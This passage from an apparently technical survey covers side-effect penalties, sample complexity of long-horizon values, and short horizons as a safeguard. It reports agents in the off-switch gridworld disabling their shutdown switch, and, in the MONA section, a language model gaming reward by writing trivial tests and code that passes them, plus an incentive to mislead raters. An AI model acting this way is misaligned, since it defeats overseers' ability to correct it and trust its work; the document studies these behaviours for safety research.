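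They also report that rollout length made no difference as long as the rollout allowed for the relevant interaction with the environment. This is expected, because the shutdown in Correction comes after two steps, so every longer rollout leads to the same comparison. In the other four worlds, even the one-step version passed. The result gives little evidence about tasks in which the last chance to prevent harm comes much later.

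Krakovna and colleagues tested their own penalties in the off-switch world, and their results mostly agreed with Turner and colleagues'. With the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch when the penalty counted only decreases in reachability or attainable utility, but not when it counted any change. With the starting-state baseline, however, none of their agents disabled it. They suggest this is because the penalty treated disabling the switch as irreversible. The difference could also come from the strength of the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues chose the best β for each penalty from values between 0.1 and 300, while Turner and colleagues' version disabled the switch only when λ was 1 or less.

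Nobody has reported a test of the discounted-sum rollouts in the off-switch world. Krakovna and colleagues left that combination out because their recursion assumes a deterministic world, and their implementation of the off-switch world was not deterministic. In their other worlds, they used rollouts in every penalty with the stepwise baseline, so their results can't be compared with the same penalties without rollouts.

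Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), states that relative reachability would pass all five gridworlds if it used the stepwise baseline and penalized any change in reachability. The original paper presented this as an expectation. It seems likely, because the failures in the table result from the baseline and from ignoring increases, but neither the thesis nor the paper reports testing that combination.

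### Whether a penalty can do without a model

To compute a rollout, the agent has to predict what happens if it does nothing. Both research groups gave their agents a perfect simulator for this, and Krakovna and colleagues left for future work the problem of computing the baseline without a model. Outside a gridworld, an agent would have to learn its model, and small errors could add up over a long rollout. Predicting a rollout is still a narrower task than planning, because the model needs to cover only the action in question and the no-ops that follow.

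One could reply that the one-step penalty works well enough in practice. *Attainable Utility Preservation* reports results from SafeLife, a set of randomly generated worlds with far more states than the gridworlds. The agent earns reward for building some patterns of cells and removing others. It should also leave existing green patterns alone, although its reward doesn't include this. Turner and his collaborators trained a neural network to compress each observation into 16 numbers and used a random weighted sum of these as the single auxiliary reward. The agent completed most of the levels without damaging the green patterns, even though it used no model or rollouts.

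Turner's explanation is that significant changes to a level are often very hard to undo. Such a change immediately shifts auxiliary values, so a one-step comparison can detect it. SafeLife therefore shows that one-step penalties can catch many side effects without rollouts, but it doesn't address harm that the agent could still prevent and won't. This penalty would miss an off-switch with a two-step delay, as it did in the gridworld.

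Rollouts don't help if the auxiliary values never depend on the harm. In a 2021 note added to the essay, Turner expects AUP to have more trouble with effects far from the agent, such as on the other side of the world, because these may not affect what the agent can achieve. If none of the delivery robot's auxiliary rewards depends on the cable, the penalty for damaging it is zero even if the rollout continues long after the cable fails.

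### When doing nothing is disastrous

An inaction rollout also assumes that doing nothing is a harmless default. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing makes the car crash. If the agent spills coffee in the car, both rollouts still lead to a crash within a few steps. Comparing them after the crash shows no difference, so the agent is not penalized for the spill.

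Rollouts make this problem worse. A one-step comparison would still show coffee on the seat of one car and in the cup of the other. The discounted sum includes this difference only until the crash. If the crash comes after three steps and γ is 0.99, the penalty is about 3 per cent of what it would be on a straight road. Longer rollouts catch more delayed harm, but they also leave more time for the disaster in the baseline to mask it.

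The opposite error happens whenever the agent steers. The no-op would lead to a crash, and staying on the road is a large change from that outcome, so the agent is penalized at every bend. Turner mentions this case in a footnote to *Attainable Utility Preservation* and argues that the stepwise comparison is sound but needs a better default than the no-op. Krakovna and colleagues largely agree and suggest following the road as the default. They add that such a default can be hard to define without referring to the task. It is fairly obvious for a car, but for an agent that manages a warehouse or writes software, the designers would have to decide what counts as carrying on normally.

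Using inaction as a baseline doesn't imply that inaction is good. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that side-effect research uses the baseline to measure impact, whereas some other work uses a similar reference to judge how well an agent performs. It describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy that judges performance this way, using the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to a human as the reference. A side-effect penalty could borrow that idea and simulate a human taking the wheel, which would remove the crash from the rollouts. The agent would then need a model of a human driver, which is much harder to obtain than a model of a car with nobody steering.

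### Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted

The plain inaction baseline handles delay without any rollouts. If the agent puts an intact vase on a conveyor belt, the vase stays intact in the comparison world, where the agent does nothing. When the real vase breaks, whether after two steps or two hundred, the agent is penalized for the difference on every step from then on. An agent that learns Q-values from these penalties can trace them back to the action that caused them, as it would any other delayed loss, but it also discounts them in the same way.

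A stepwise baseline can discourage an agent from cleaning up after itself. Suppose the delivery robot has already driven over the cable because the delivery was worth the penalty. The stepwise baseline now treats the cable's failure as the default, so if the penalty applies to any change, the robot would be penalized a second time for mending the cable. Rollouts don't alter this, because they also start from the robot's current situation. If the robot were instead compared with one that had never left the depot, mending the cable would reduce the penalty.

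But the agent has the same reason to undo its useful work, as the vase experiment showed. A penalty that measures only distance from the untouched world doesn't distinguish repairing a cable from putting a rescued vase back on the belt, because both bring the world closer to how it would have been without the agent.

The task reward can make that distinction. Suppose the agent receives a penalty of 0.2 on every step for the difference between an intact vase and a broken one. If it receives a single reward of 1 for taking the vase off the belt, it gains nothing by keeping the vase safe afterwards, and it can end the penalty by putting the vase back. If it instead receives 0.5 on every step while the vase is safe, it gets a net 0.3 per step by keeping the vase safe and nothing by putting it back. The agent would then leave the vase alone but still have a reason to mend the cable, because no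 task reward depends on the cable staying damaged. This approach requires designers to describe the finished task as a condition that should last, which is easier for a rescued vase than for parcel delivery, where success is a series of separate events.

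## How much data long-horizon values need

A penalty such as AUP depends on accurate auxiliary values, and outside a small simulation an agent has to learn these from experience. Raising the discount factor gives late losses more weight but also raises the sample complexity, the number of observed transitions an agent needs to reach a given accuracy with a given probability.

### Matching upper and lower bounds

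Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, studied how many transitions an agent needs to learn optimal Q-values when every reward lies between 0 and 1. They assume a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the agent asks about. The agent therefore never has to find its way to a rarely visited state. Suppose there are N state-action pairs, and every Q-value should be within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of transitions is then proportional to

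N log(N/δ) / ((1−γ)³ε²).

A simple algorithm achieves this by sampling every state-action pair equally often, using the observed frequencies as transition probabilities, and running Bellman updates on the resulting model. Azar and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form, which holds for every algorithm that meets the accuracy requirement on all problems of this kind. The best earlier upper bound grew with the fourth power of 1/(1−γ), and the best earlier lower bound with the second power.

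The two bounds have the same form, but the upper bound multiplies the expression by 68 and the lower bound divides it by 8,100. They therefore differ by a factor of about 550,000, ignoring small differences in the logarithms. The bounds show how the need for data grows with γ, but they are too far apart for a designer to use in deciding how many transitions to collect.

### Where the three powers come from

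An error in the estimated transition probabilities affects the calculation at every step, so about 1/(1−γ) one-step errors add up. Each error is larger when the value of the next state varies more. Values can be as large as 1/(1−γ), so a cautious calculation assumes a standard deviation of that size. With n samples per state-action pair, each one-step error is then about 1/((1−γ)√n), and the total is about 1/((1−γ)²√n). Reducing the total to ε takes n proportional to 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²), which is the older bound.

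Azar and colleagues remove one power of 1/(1−γ) by showing that the next state's value can't be as uncertain as the worst case at every step. The variance of the return is a discounted sum of the one-step variances, and it can't exceed 1/(1−γ)² because the return never exceeds 1/(1−γ). Spread over 1/(1−γ) steps, that limit allows an average one-step variance of about 1/(1−γ). So two of the three remaining powers come from errors adding up over the horizon, an effect that is squared in the sample count, and the third comes from the randomness of the next state's value.

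The lower bound uses a state that gives a reward of 1 per step and nearly always leads back to itself. For the delivery robot, this could be an auxiliary reward of 1 for every step on which the cable works. If the cable survives each step with probability p, the value of a working cable is 1/(1−γp). At γ = 0.99, the proof sets p so that the cable fails about once in 297 steps, which gives a value of 75. An error of 0.00018 in p changes this value by 1, and reducing the standard error of p to that level takes about 104,000 observations. At γ = 0.9, the proof sets p so that the cable fails about once in 27 steps, which gives a value of 7.5. Estimating this value with the same absolute accuracy takes about 91 observations.

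### Absolute and relative accuracy

Moving γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies 1/(1−γ) by 10 and the bound by 1,000 if ε stays the same. But the largest possible value also rises, from 10 to 100. If the allowed error ε grows in proportion, say from 0.5 to 5, the ε² in the denominator grows by a factor of 100, so the bound grows only tenfold.

| γ | Largest possible value | Data for a fixed absolute error (γ = 0.9 is 1) | Data for a fixed relative error (γ = 0.9 is 1) |
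|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 0.996 | 250 | 15,625 | 25 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 |

Azar and colleagues' upper bound covers only errors below 1, so it doesn't by itself justify the last column. *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2020) proves the same rate for errors up to 1/(1−γ). Its main result is about finding a policy whose value is within ε of the best.

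Accurate value estimates don't guarantee an equally good policy. Sidford, Wang and colleagues (2019) note in *Near-Optimal Time and Sample Complexities for Solving Discounted Markov Decision Process* that an agent that acts greedily on values with an error of ε can end up with a policy that is ε/(1−γ) worse than the best, because it can repeat a small mistake at every step. Making the values accurate enough to offset this would increase the number of samples needed from the cube of 1/(1−γ) to its fifth power. They avoid the increase with an algorithm that keeps its value estimates at or below what its current policy achieves, so that accurate estimates do guarantee an equally good policy. An AUP agent uses only the values for its auxiliary rewards and never follows the policies, so its penalty depends on the accuracy of the values.

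### How small a change the penalty has to detect

How accurately an auxiliary value must be estimated depends on the change the penalty is meant to detect. Suppose an auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step on which a doorway is clear. Blocking the doorway for one step lowers the value by about 1, whether the total is 10 or 100. Detecting this takes a fixed absolute accuracy, so the data required grows with the cube of the effective horizon. If an action instead permanently removes a quarter of the value, the loss is 2.5 out of 10 or 25 out of 100, and a fixed relative accuracy is enough.

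The table applies the bound to these two cases and to a cable that fails permanently 20 steps after the robot drives over it. We assume that the allowed error is a fixed fraction of the change. The amounts of data are multiples of the amount needed for the passing change at γ = 0.9.

| Change in the auxiliary value | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doorway blocked for one step | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
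| A quarter of the value lost for good | 0.16 | 1.6 | 16 |
| Cable fails for good after 20 steps | 0.68 | 0.15 | 1.0 |

For the cable, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces the data needed by more than three quarters. Discounting at γ = 0.9 removes most of the failure's effect, so the failure lowers the value by only 1.2 out of 10. At γ = 0.99 it lowers the value by 82 out of 100, which is much easier to distinguish from an estimation error.

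These figures are inferred from a worst-case bound, and none of the papers tests them. They may overstate how much data is needed for small changes, because the penalty uses the difference between two Q-values. If both values depend on the same estimates for later states, part of the error cancels.

If designers scale the penalty by the total auxiliary value, a temporary change would add only about 0.01 to the penalty at γ = 0.99, before multiplying by λ, so missing the change matters little. The off-switch is an exception, but in that case the one-step penalty is too small to deter the agent no matter how accurately it learns the values.

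### Many auxiliary rewards from the same transitions

An agent can use more auxiliary reward functions without needing much more data. The reward function doesn't affect which state follows a given action, so an agent that has estimated the transition probabilities can compute Q-values for any known reward. Li and colleagues describe this as a general advantage of model-based methods, because an agent can reuse its learned model for new tasks without collecting new samples.

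The bound of Azar and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the extra data needed for m reward functions chosen before the agent collects its data. Allowing each function a failure probability of δ/m is enough, and this changes only the logarithmic term in the bound. With 100 state-action pairs and δ = 0.05, going from one function to 30, the number in the gridworld experiments, raises that term from 10.1 to 13.5. The agent therefore needs about a third more data, but it has to run the Bellman updates 30 times, once for each function.

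A model-free agent can also share data if its method is off-policy, meaning it can learn about one way of behaving from transitions produced by another. Q-learning is off-policy, so it can use each observed transition to update the Q-values for every auxiliary reward. Without a generative model, however, the agent has to visit all the states that matter for any of these rewards.

### Results that weaken the dependence on the horizon

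Limiting the total reward can remove the horizon from the bound. Li, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that rewards are never negative and add up to at most 1 over an episode. With a fixed number of states and actions, the number of episodes their algorithm needs doesn't depend on how long the episodes are. Jiang and Agarwal had conjectured in 2018 that this number must grow as a power of the episode length.

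But an episode that is ten times as long also contains ten times as many transitions, so the data still grows tenfold, as it does for a fixed relative error. The two cases match because capping the total reward at 1 makes ε a share of the largest possible return. The number of episodes depends on the horizon again if the agent has to detect a brief change. A change that lasts one step out of 1,000 may shift the total by only 0.001, so ε has to be at least that small, and the number of episodes in the bound grows with 1/ε⁵.

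The bound also grows exponentially with the number of states. With 25 states and 4 actions, it would be on the order of 100²⁵, or 10⁵⁰, episodes, even if the unspecified constant in the exponent were 1. A generative model reduces the corresponding factor to about 6 × 10¹⁰, still before accounting for ε.

A different approach limits H, the measure of the starting state's influence that Zurek and Chen also use to choose γ and call the span. In place of the cube they obtain a bound proportional to

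N · H / ((1−γ)²ε²).

If H is 10, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies this bound by 100 instead of 1,000. At a fixed relative error, the bound doesn't grow. The result requires an effective horizon of at least H and a weakly communicating process, in which the agent can get from any recurring state to any other.

*Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs* (Zurek and Chen, 2024) explains why this doesn't contradict the lower bound of Azar and colleagues. The bound uses a different worst case for each γ, whereas a designer usually faces one fixed world and adjusts γ. For example, estimating the value of the cable that fails about once in 297 steps with a standard error of 1 takes about 104,000 observations at γ = 0.99, 9.2 million at 0.999 and 23 million at 0.9999. The number levels off near 26 million because extending the horizon further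 adds hardly any steps on which the cable might be working.

If the agent can leave some states for good and end up in one of several places, the span alone is not enough to bound the data it needs. Zurek and Chen's 2024 bound for general processes replaces H with H + B, where B is the longest average time any policy can spend in states it will eventually leave forever. In the four-state trap described earlier, an agent that takes the gain every time needs 1,110 steps on average to reach the trap, so B is at least 1,110. At γ = 0.99 this is more than ten times the effective horizon, so the new bound is no better than the old one. The improvement therefore disappears when harm is slow to arrive and permanent, which is the case that worries safety researchers most.

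The earlier span-based methods also require the value of H in advance. *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (Zurek and Chen, 2025) removes this requirement for weakly communicating processes when the goal is a high long-run average reward. Given n samples per pair, its algorithm tries effective horizons that are powers of two between √n and n. For each horizon, it computes a policy and a cautious lower estimate of that policy's average reward, then keeps the policy with the highest estimate. With 10,000 samples per pair, it tries seven horizons, from 128 to 8,192 steps.

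That algorithm has a simulator and can sample any state. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) proves that for an agent that has to earn reward while it learns, not knowing H makes an initial loss of reward of order H²N unavoidable. The proof compares a world in which a reward arrives only after a long delay with one that has a small span. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in has to keep exploring in case there is a late reward, and this exploration is wasted if there isn't. With H = 100 and 100 state-action pairs, the loss is on the order of a million.

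### A single auxiliary reward in SafeLife

All these bounds depend on the number of state-action pairs. Learning about each pair separately is impossible in practice in SafeLife, where levels have billions of possible states. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) instead used neural networks, which can apply what they learn in one state to similar states but have none of the guarantees above.

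In the main experiments, they trained each AUP agent in three stages:

1. For 100,000 steps, the agent moved at random. A network then learned to compress its observations into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward.
2. For 1 million steps, a second network learned the Q-values of this reward.
3. For 3.9 million steps, the agent learned the task with the AUP penalty, while its auxiliary Q-values stayed fixed. The penalty weight λ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1, so that the agent could learn the task before side effects became expensive.

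The comparison agent used the same learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), without a penalty. The side-effect score measures how much the green patterns at the end of an episode differ from how they would have looked without the agent. In three tasks, agents earned reward for maintaining grey cells in marked areas, and in the fourth for removing red cells.

| Task | Side effects compared with PPO | Task reward compared with PPO |
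|---|---|---|
| Grey cells, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Grey cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Grey cells, with new yellow cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| Red cells | About 75% | Similar |

One simpler method penalized every difference from the starting state. It caused fewer side effects than AUP on the red-cell task and on the task with more green patterns, where the surroundings change little by themselves. When new cells appeared at random, it usually earned no reward. AUP did reasonably well in both kinds of world, although Turner and colleagues evaluated these agents on the levels used for training.

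They also varied the number of auxiliary rewards from one to eight on the easy grey-cell task. One worked well and more than two worked poorly, although adding more had reduced side effects in the gridworlds. The paper does not establish why. One possible cause is poorly learned Q-values, since the rewards that combined several compressed numbers were harder to learn.

Each extra function also needed its own million steps of training here, so eight would take twice as many steps as learning the task itself. The functions could not share transitions, as they can in Q-learning, because the training method learned from the agent's current behaviour. Turner and colleagues suggest using off-policy learning instead. They also suggest learning only the difference in value between each action and doing nothing, which would directly train the quantity the penalty uses.

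The experiments used a discount factor of γ = 0.97, which gives an effective horizon of about 33 steps. An effect that appears 100 steps after an action keeps only 5 per cent of its weight in the auxiliary values. On the task with more green patterns, AUP episodes lasted about 780 steps on average by the end of training. The score is based on the state at the end of the episode, so it counts immediate damage together with damage that spread long after the agent caused it. The results therefore show that a short-horizon penalty can prevent many side effects in a large world, but not how many of those were delayed.

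### When more data is not enough

Under Azar and colleagues' bound, four times as much data halves the error, but with neural networks the error may stop shrinking. Park, Frans and colleagues tested this in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025), using offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. They collected up to a billion transitions for each of four simulated robot tasks, about 1,000 times the usual amount. Four standard methods often stopped improving well below full success, and all four failed completely at rearranging eight cubes. A network 35 times larger helped on some tasks but did not solve the problem.

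Park and colleagues attribute much of this to errors that build up over Bellman updates. Each update uses the estimated value of the next state, so it copies any error in that value and may add one of its own. They isolated the effect in a chain of up to 4,096 states, where one of two actions leads forward and the other sends the agent back to the start. As the chain got longer, performance dropped faster with ordinary one-step updates than with updates that span 64 steps. Both methods fitted their immediate targets about equally well, but the one-step Q-values were much further from the true ones, and the error grew with distance from the goal.

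The target of an n-step update is the sum of n discounted rewards from the data and the discounted Q-value of the best action in the state that follows. A planner that uses a terminal value calculates the same kind of sum. With n = 64, information from the end of a 4,096-state chain reaches the start in 64 updates, compared with 4,096 one-step updates. If every update added an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the estimate at the start of the chain would be off by about 0.64 instead of 41.

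Park and colleagues call this horizon reduction. The agent still gives later rewards as much weight as before, because the discount factor stays the same and the Q-value at the end of the target estimates all the rewards that follow. On the robot tasks, n-step updates substantially improved results in many cases, with the same network and data. Some tasks, such as the cubes, also required dividing the policy into two levels, one that picks an intermediate goal and one that reaches it. SHARSA, the method the paper proposes, combines this division with n-step values. Only SHARSA and a variant of it made real progress on all four tasks, and neither mastered them all. Both n-step updates and SHARSA assume that the recorded behaviour is close to optimal over short stretches.

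Shortening the horizon is dangerous if the method ignores the value of what comes after the cutoff. Nidadala and Guthi (2026), in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, construct a case in which a greedy action earns 1 at each of 11 steps, but choosing it even once triggers a large penalty after the last step. If the penalty is 100, always choosing the greedy action yields −89 and never choosing it yields 0. A learner that adds up only the first 11 rewards scores the greedy policy at 11, so it will prefer that policy no matter how much data it has. An n-step update with an accurate final Q-value would include the penalty, so this example isn't evidence against Park and colleagues' method.

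In two further examples, the learner sees only segments that begin after the decisive first action and end before its consequence appears. The segments look the same whichever action came first, so the learner cannot tell from them which was better. These results follow almost directly from what the examples leave out, but developers can leave out the same information by accident when they cut long recordings into short pieces. If each piece of the delivery robot's log begins after it has crossed the cable and ends before the cable fails, the robot cannot learn to take the detour from any number of such pieces.

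## When a shorter horizon works better

Long-horizon values take a lot of data to learn, so an agent with little data may do better if it plans with a lower discount factor than the one people use to judge its behaviour. Some safety researchers favour shorter horizons for a different reason. An agent rewarded in training only for short-term results has no incentive to learn a long plan that its overseers would reject.

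### A bound with two opposing terms

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, analysed a planner that estimates transition probabilities from n observations of each state-action pair. It computes the best policy for this estimated model using a planning discount γ no higher than the evaluation discount γₑ. The planner knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and R. With probability at least 1 − δ, the value of its policy in the real environment, at γₑ, falls short of the best by at most

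R · [ 1/(1−γₑ) − 1/(1−γ) ] + 2R/(1−γ)² · √( ln(2NP/δ) / 2n ),

where N is the number of state-action pairs and P is the number of policies that could be optimal.

The first term is a bias, equal to the total weight that the lower discount factor removes from future rewards, multiplied by the largest reward. It is zero when the two discount factors are equal and grows as γ falls. The second term is an estimation error. It grows as γ rises, because mistakes in the model add up over more steps, and shrinks as n increases.

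With R = 1, a planning discount of 0.9 and an evaluation discount of 0.99, the bias term is 100 − 10 = 90. No policy can lose more than 100, so even if the planner's model is perfect, the bound guarantees only that it loses at most 90. The table adds the estimation error for a problem with 10 states and two actions, using δ = 0.05 and counting all 1,024 policies.

| Observations of each pair | Bound at γ = 0.9 | Bound at γ = 0.99 |
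|---|---|---|
| 100 | 142 | 5,218 |
| 10,000 | 95 | 522 |
| 1,000,000 | 91 | 52 |

Any entry above 100 is uninformative. The bound is lower at 0.9 than at 0.99 until the planner has about 330,000 observations of each pair, far more than such a small problem should need, so the formula is more useful for its general shape than for its exact values. If P stays fixed, the effective horizon that minimises the bound grows with the square root of n, from about 10 steps at 10,000 observations to 19 at 40,000.

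### The number of policies that could be optimal

Jiang and colleagues explain that a shorter horizon can help by reducing overfitting. Suppose the planner knows the states, actions and rewards but not the transition probabilities. When the discount factor γ is 0, only the policy that always takes the highest immediate reward can be optimal (barring ties). Raising γ never removes a policy from the set of those that could be optimal, and usually adds some. When γ is close enough to 1, a problem with 10 states and two actions has at least 2⁸ = 256 such policies. Having more of them makes it more likely that one looks best only because of errors in the estimated model.

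Arumugam, Abel and colleagues call this planner overfitting (*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). They estimated P for problems of the same size by drawing transition probabilities at random. The number of candidates grew gradually with γ, to about 20 at γ = 0.99. That count is far below 256 because random draws rarely produce the special transition probabilities that make the other policies optimal.

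In a problem this small, P barely affects the bound. Increasing P from 20 to 1,024 raises the estimation error by about a fifth, while raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the error by 100 because of the factor 1/(1−γ)². P matters more in large problems, because its logarithm can grow in proportion to the number of states.

Arumugam and colleagues also report that the bound is lowest at γ = 0 with fewer than 50,000 samples and at γ = 0.99 with more than 900,000. The 50,000 figure doesn't follow from the formula, which gives a bound of 95 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0 with 10,000 observations of each pair.

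### The best planning discount rises with the amount of data

Jiang and colleagues tested their prediction on 1,000 random problems with 10 states and two actions. Each action led to one of five randomly chosen states, average rewards lay between 0 and 1, and the evaluation discount was 0.99. The planner learned its model from 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of 10 random actions each.

As the planning discount rose, the chosen policy kept improving in the estimated model, but its loss in the real problem fell and then rose. The best planning discount increased with the number of runs. Averaged over all problems, it stayed between 0.4 and 0.65, far below the evaluation discount. In one typical problem, the average loss was at most about 5 at every planning discount, which shows how pessimistic the bound is.

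A designer can choose the planning discount factor by cross-validation. Jiang and colleagues divided the data into three parts, computed policies from two and evaluated them on a model learned from the third. For every amount of data tested, cross-validation did almost as well as the best fixed discount factor.

The same pattern appeared for lookahead depth in a planner that had an accurate simulator but could run only a limited number of simulations. An intermediate depth gave the highest reward, and the best depth increased as the number of simulated trajectories rose from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000.

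Arumugam and colleagues repeated the experiment with random problems and got similar results. They then left the discount factor at 0.99 and instead had the planner assume that it would act at random with probability ε on every step. A policy that depends on exact details of the model scores worse under this assumption. Intermediate values of ε worked best, and the best value fell as the data increased.

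Knowledge from earlier tasks can also justify a longer horizon. In *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022), an agent faces a series of tasks with similar transition probabilities. It starts each task with the average of its earlier models, then mixes in new observations. Suppose no transition probability differs from its average across tasks by more than 0.1. After many tasks, the agent gives the earlier models 83 per cent of the weight when it has 20 observations of each state-action pair, and 17 per cent when it has 500. In a test where the agent received the true average model, giving that model more weight lowered the planning loss and raised the discount factor that worked best for planning, much as additional data did.

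One horizon may not suit every part of a problem. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) sets the horizon separately for each state, based on how much model error accumulates around that state. The planner can then stop early where its model is inaccurate and still look far ahead elsewhere.

### Discounting as regularisation

A lower discount factor can help even if the agent never builds a model. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) shows that, for several common learning methods, lowering the discount factor has the same effect as adding a penalty on large value estimates. Adding such a penalty to discourage overfitting is called regularisation.

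Suppose the agent estimates the value V of each state under a fixed policy. At γ = 0.9, it adjusts V(s) in proportion to r + 0.9V(s′) − V(s). Now suppose the discount factor is 0.99, the rewards are 1.1 times as large, and there is a penalty of 0.05 · V(s)². The adjustment becomes proportional to

1.1r + 0.99V(s′) − V(s) − 0.1V(s) = 1.1 · [ r + 0.9V(s′) − V(s) ].

This is the original adjustment multiplied by 1.1, and a slightly lower learning rate cancels that factor. The two methods therefore produce exactly the same estimates.

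Amit and colleagues compared discount factors on 1,000 random 4 × 4 gridworlds, with an evaluation discount factor of 0.99. Lowering the discount factor reduced the error in the estimated values most when the agent had little data, when the data covered the states evenly, and when the process was slow to leave its starting region. Even coverage matters because a lower discount factor acts as a penalty applied each time the agent visits a state, so it has little effect on rarely visited states.

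Petrik and Scherrer (2008), in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, found that an artificially low discount factor could greatly improve results in Tetris, where the errors came from approximating the values rather than from a shortage of data. They showed that the standard error bounds were too loose to explain the improvement and derived tighter bounds for tasks with sporadic rewards.

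### When a short horizon costs little

The bias term of 90 is calculated as if a short-sighted planner misses everything the lower discount factor removes. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari, 2016) gives tighter, problem-specific bounds. One depends on how much the choice of action can change the probabilities of the next state and how much the optimal value varies between states. If switching actions moves at most 1 per cent of the probability to other states, and optimal values at γ = 0.9 differ by at most 2, the bound on the bias falls from 90 to about 9. If actions have no influence on the next state, the bound is zero, and an agent that considers only immediate rewards behaves optimally.

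Lefebvre and Durand tighten this result by counting only the states in which the short-sighted and far-sighted policies choose different actions. They also extend it to agents that can't observe the true state and must rely on past observations. They conclude that a shorter horizon might help, especially for such agents. One plausible reason is that an agent unsure of its state can only compare values averaged over several possible states, and these averages tend to differ less than the values of the individual states.

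### Rare harms hidden in a better average

These results only weakly support using a short horizon when actions can cause late harm. In the random problems of Jiang and colleagues, each action moves the agent at random to one of five of the ten states, so the effect of a single choice fades within a few steps. The problems were also not designed to include rare, large losses. The tighter bounds do not justify a short horizon in the shortcut example, because taking the shortcut changes the next state completely, and a state that leads to a loss of 10 is much worse than one that doesn't.

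A shorter horizon can raise an agent's average return even though the agent causes more late harm. Suppose that 1 in 100 of an agent's choices is between the shortcut and the detour, with the loss arriving after 100 steps. Lowering the planning discount from 0.99 to 0.9 reduces overfitting and improves the result of every other choice by 0.2. It also makes the agent take the shortcut, which lowers the plain sum of rewards by 9. The average change per choice is 0.99 × 0.2 − 0.01 × 9, or about +0.11. A designer who compares average returns would choose 0.9, and the agent would then cause the loss whenever it had the choice.

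Cross-validation has the same weakness because it also compares averages. If the loss never occurs in the recorded runs, the validation data give no reason to prefer the higher discount factor.

Designers could shorten the horizon only for the task reward and have the agent estimate harm separately, with a higher discount factor. With γ = 0.9 for the task and 0.99 for harm, the loss after 100 steps counts as 3.66, which outweighs the gain of 1. For a planner with a fixed lookahead depth, a terminal value for harm can serve the same purpose. If designers already know which actions are dangerous, they can instead impose a constraint, such as a ban on driving over cables.

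A separate estimate of harm still needs data that include the harm. Like an auxiliary value, it may also miss damage that the agent could repair but won't.

Designers could also use a form of regularisation that doesn't reduce the weight of late losses. For example, a planner could assume that the agent will sometimes act at random. The shortcut's loss would still count in full, apart from ordinary discounting, because nothing the agent does later affects it. A penalty on large value estimates is less suitable because Amit and colleagues show that it can be equivalent to a lower discount factor. None of these studies tests a separate harm horizon or random-action planning on rare, late harms.

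### A short horizon as a safeguard

The safety argument concerns harm that an agent causes by planning ahead. In reward hacking, an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) singles out multi-step reward hacking, which requires at least two steps that work only together. Overseers may find each step harmless by itself and miss the plan.

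Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), trains each action only on the reward for that step, which amounts to setting γ = 0. This reward can include an overseer's approval, which is an estimate of how useful the action will be later:

MONA reward = immediate reward + approval.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards for later steps as well as its immediate reward. Under MONA, those later rewards do not affect how the agent learns to choose the action, so it has no incentive to set up a later hack. Farquhar and colleagues prove this with a causal diagram. The same proof shows that the agent still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by misleading a human rater.

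Approval gives the agent foresight much as a terminal value does for a planner that looks one step ahead, so exact approval is enough for optimal behaviour. If the approval for an action equals the value of the next state under a human expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Unlike other uses of a terminal value, MONA requires the estimate to come from the overseer's predictions rather than the observed results of the agent's actions.

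An overseer who knows that the cable will fail can give the shortcut an approval of −10. The agent then scores the shortcut at −9 and takes the detour. If the overseer doesn't know about the damage and gives an approval of 0, the agent takes the shortcut. MONA therefore relies on the overseer to foresee delayed effects. It can prevent harmful plans that only the agent would understand, but it doesn't help with harm that the overseer fails to predict.

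### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments built to allow multi-step hacking. In each, both methods used the same rewards, but only ordinary training passed later rewards back to earlier actions.

In the first environment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem well. Ordinary training led the model to write very simple tests and then code that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. A prompt had told the model to write incorrect solutions at first, so that training had something to improve.

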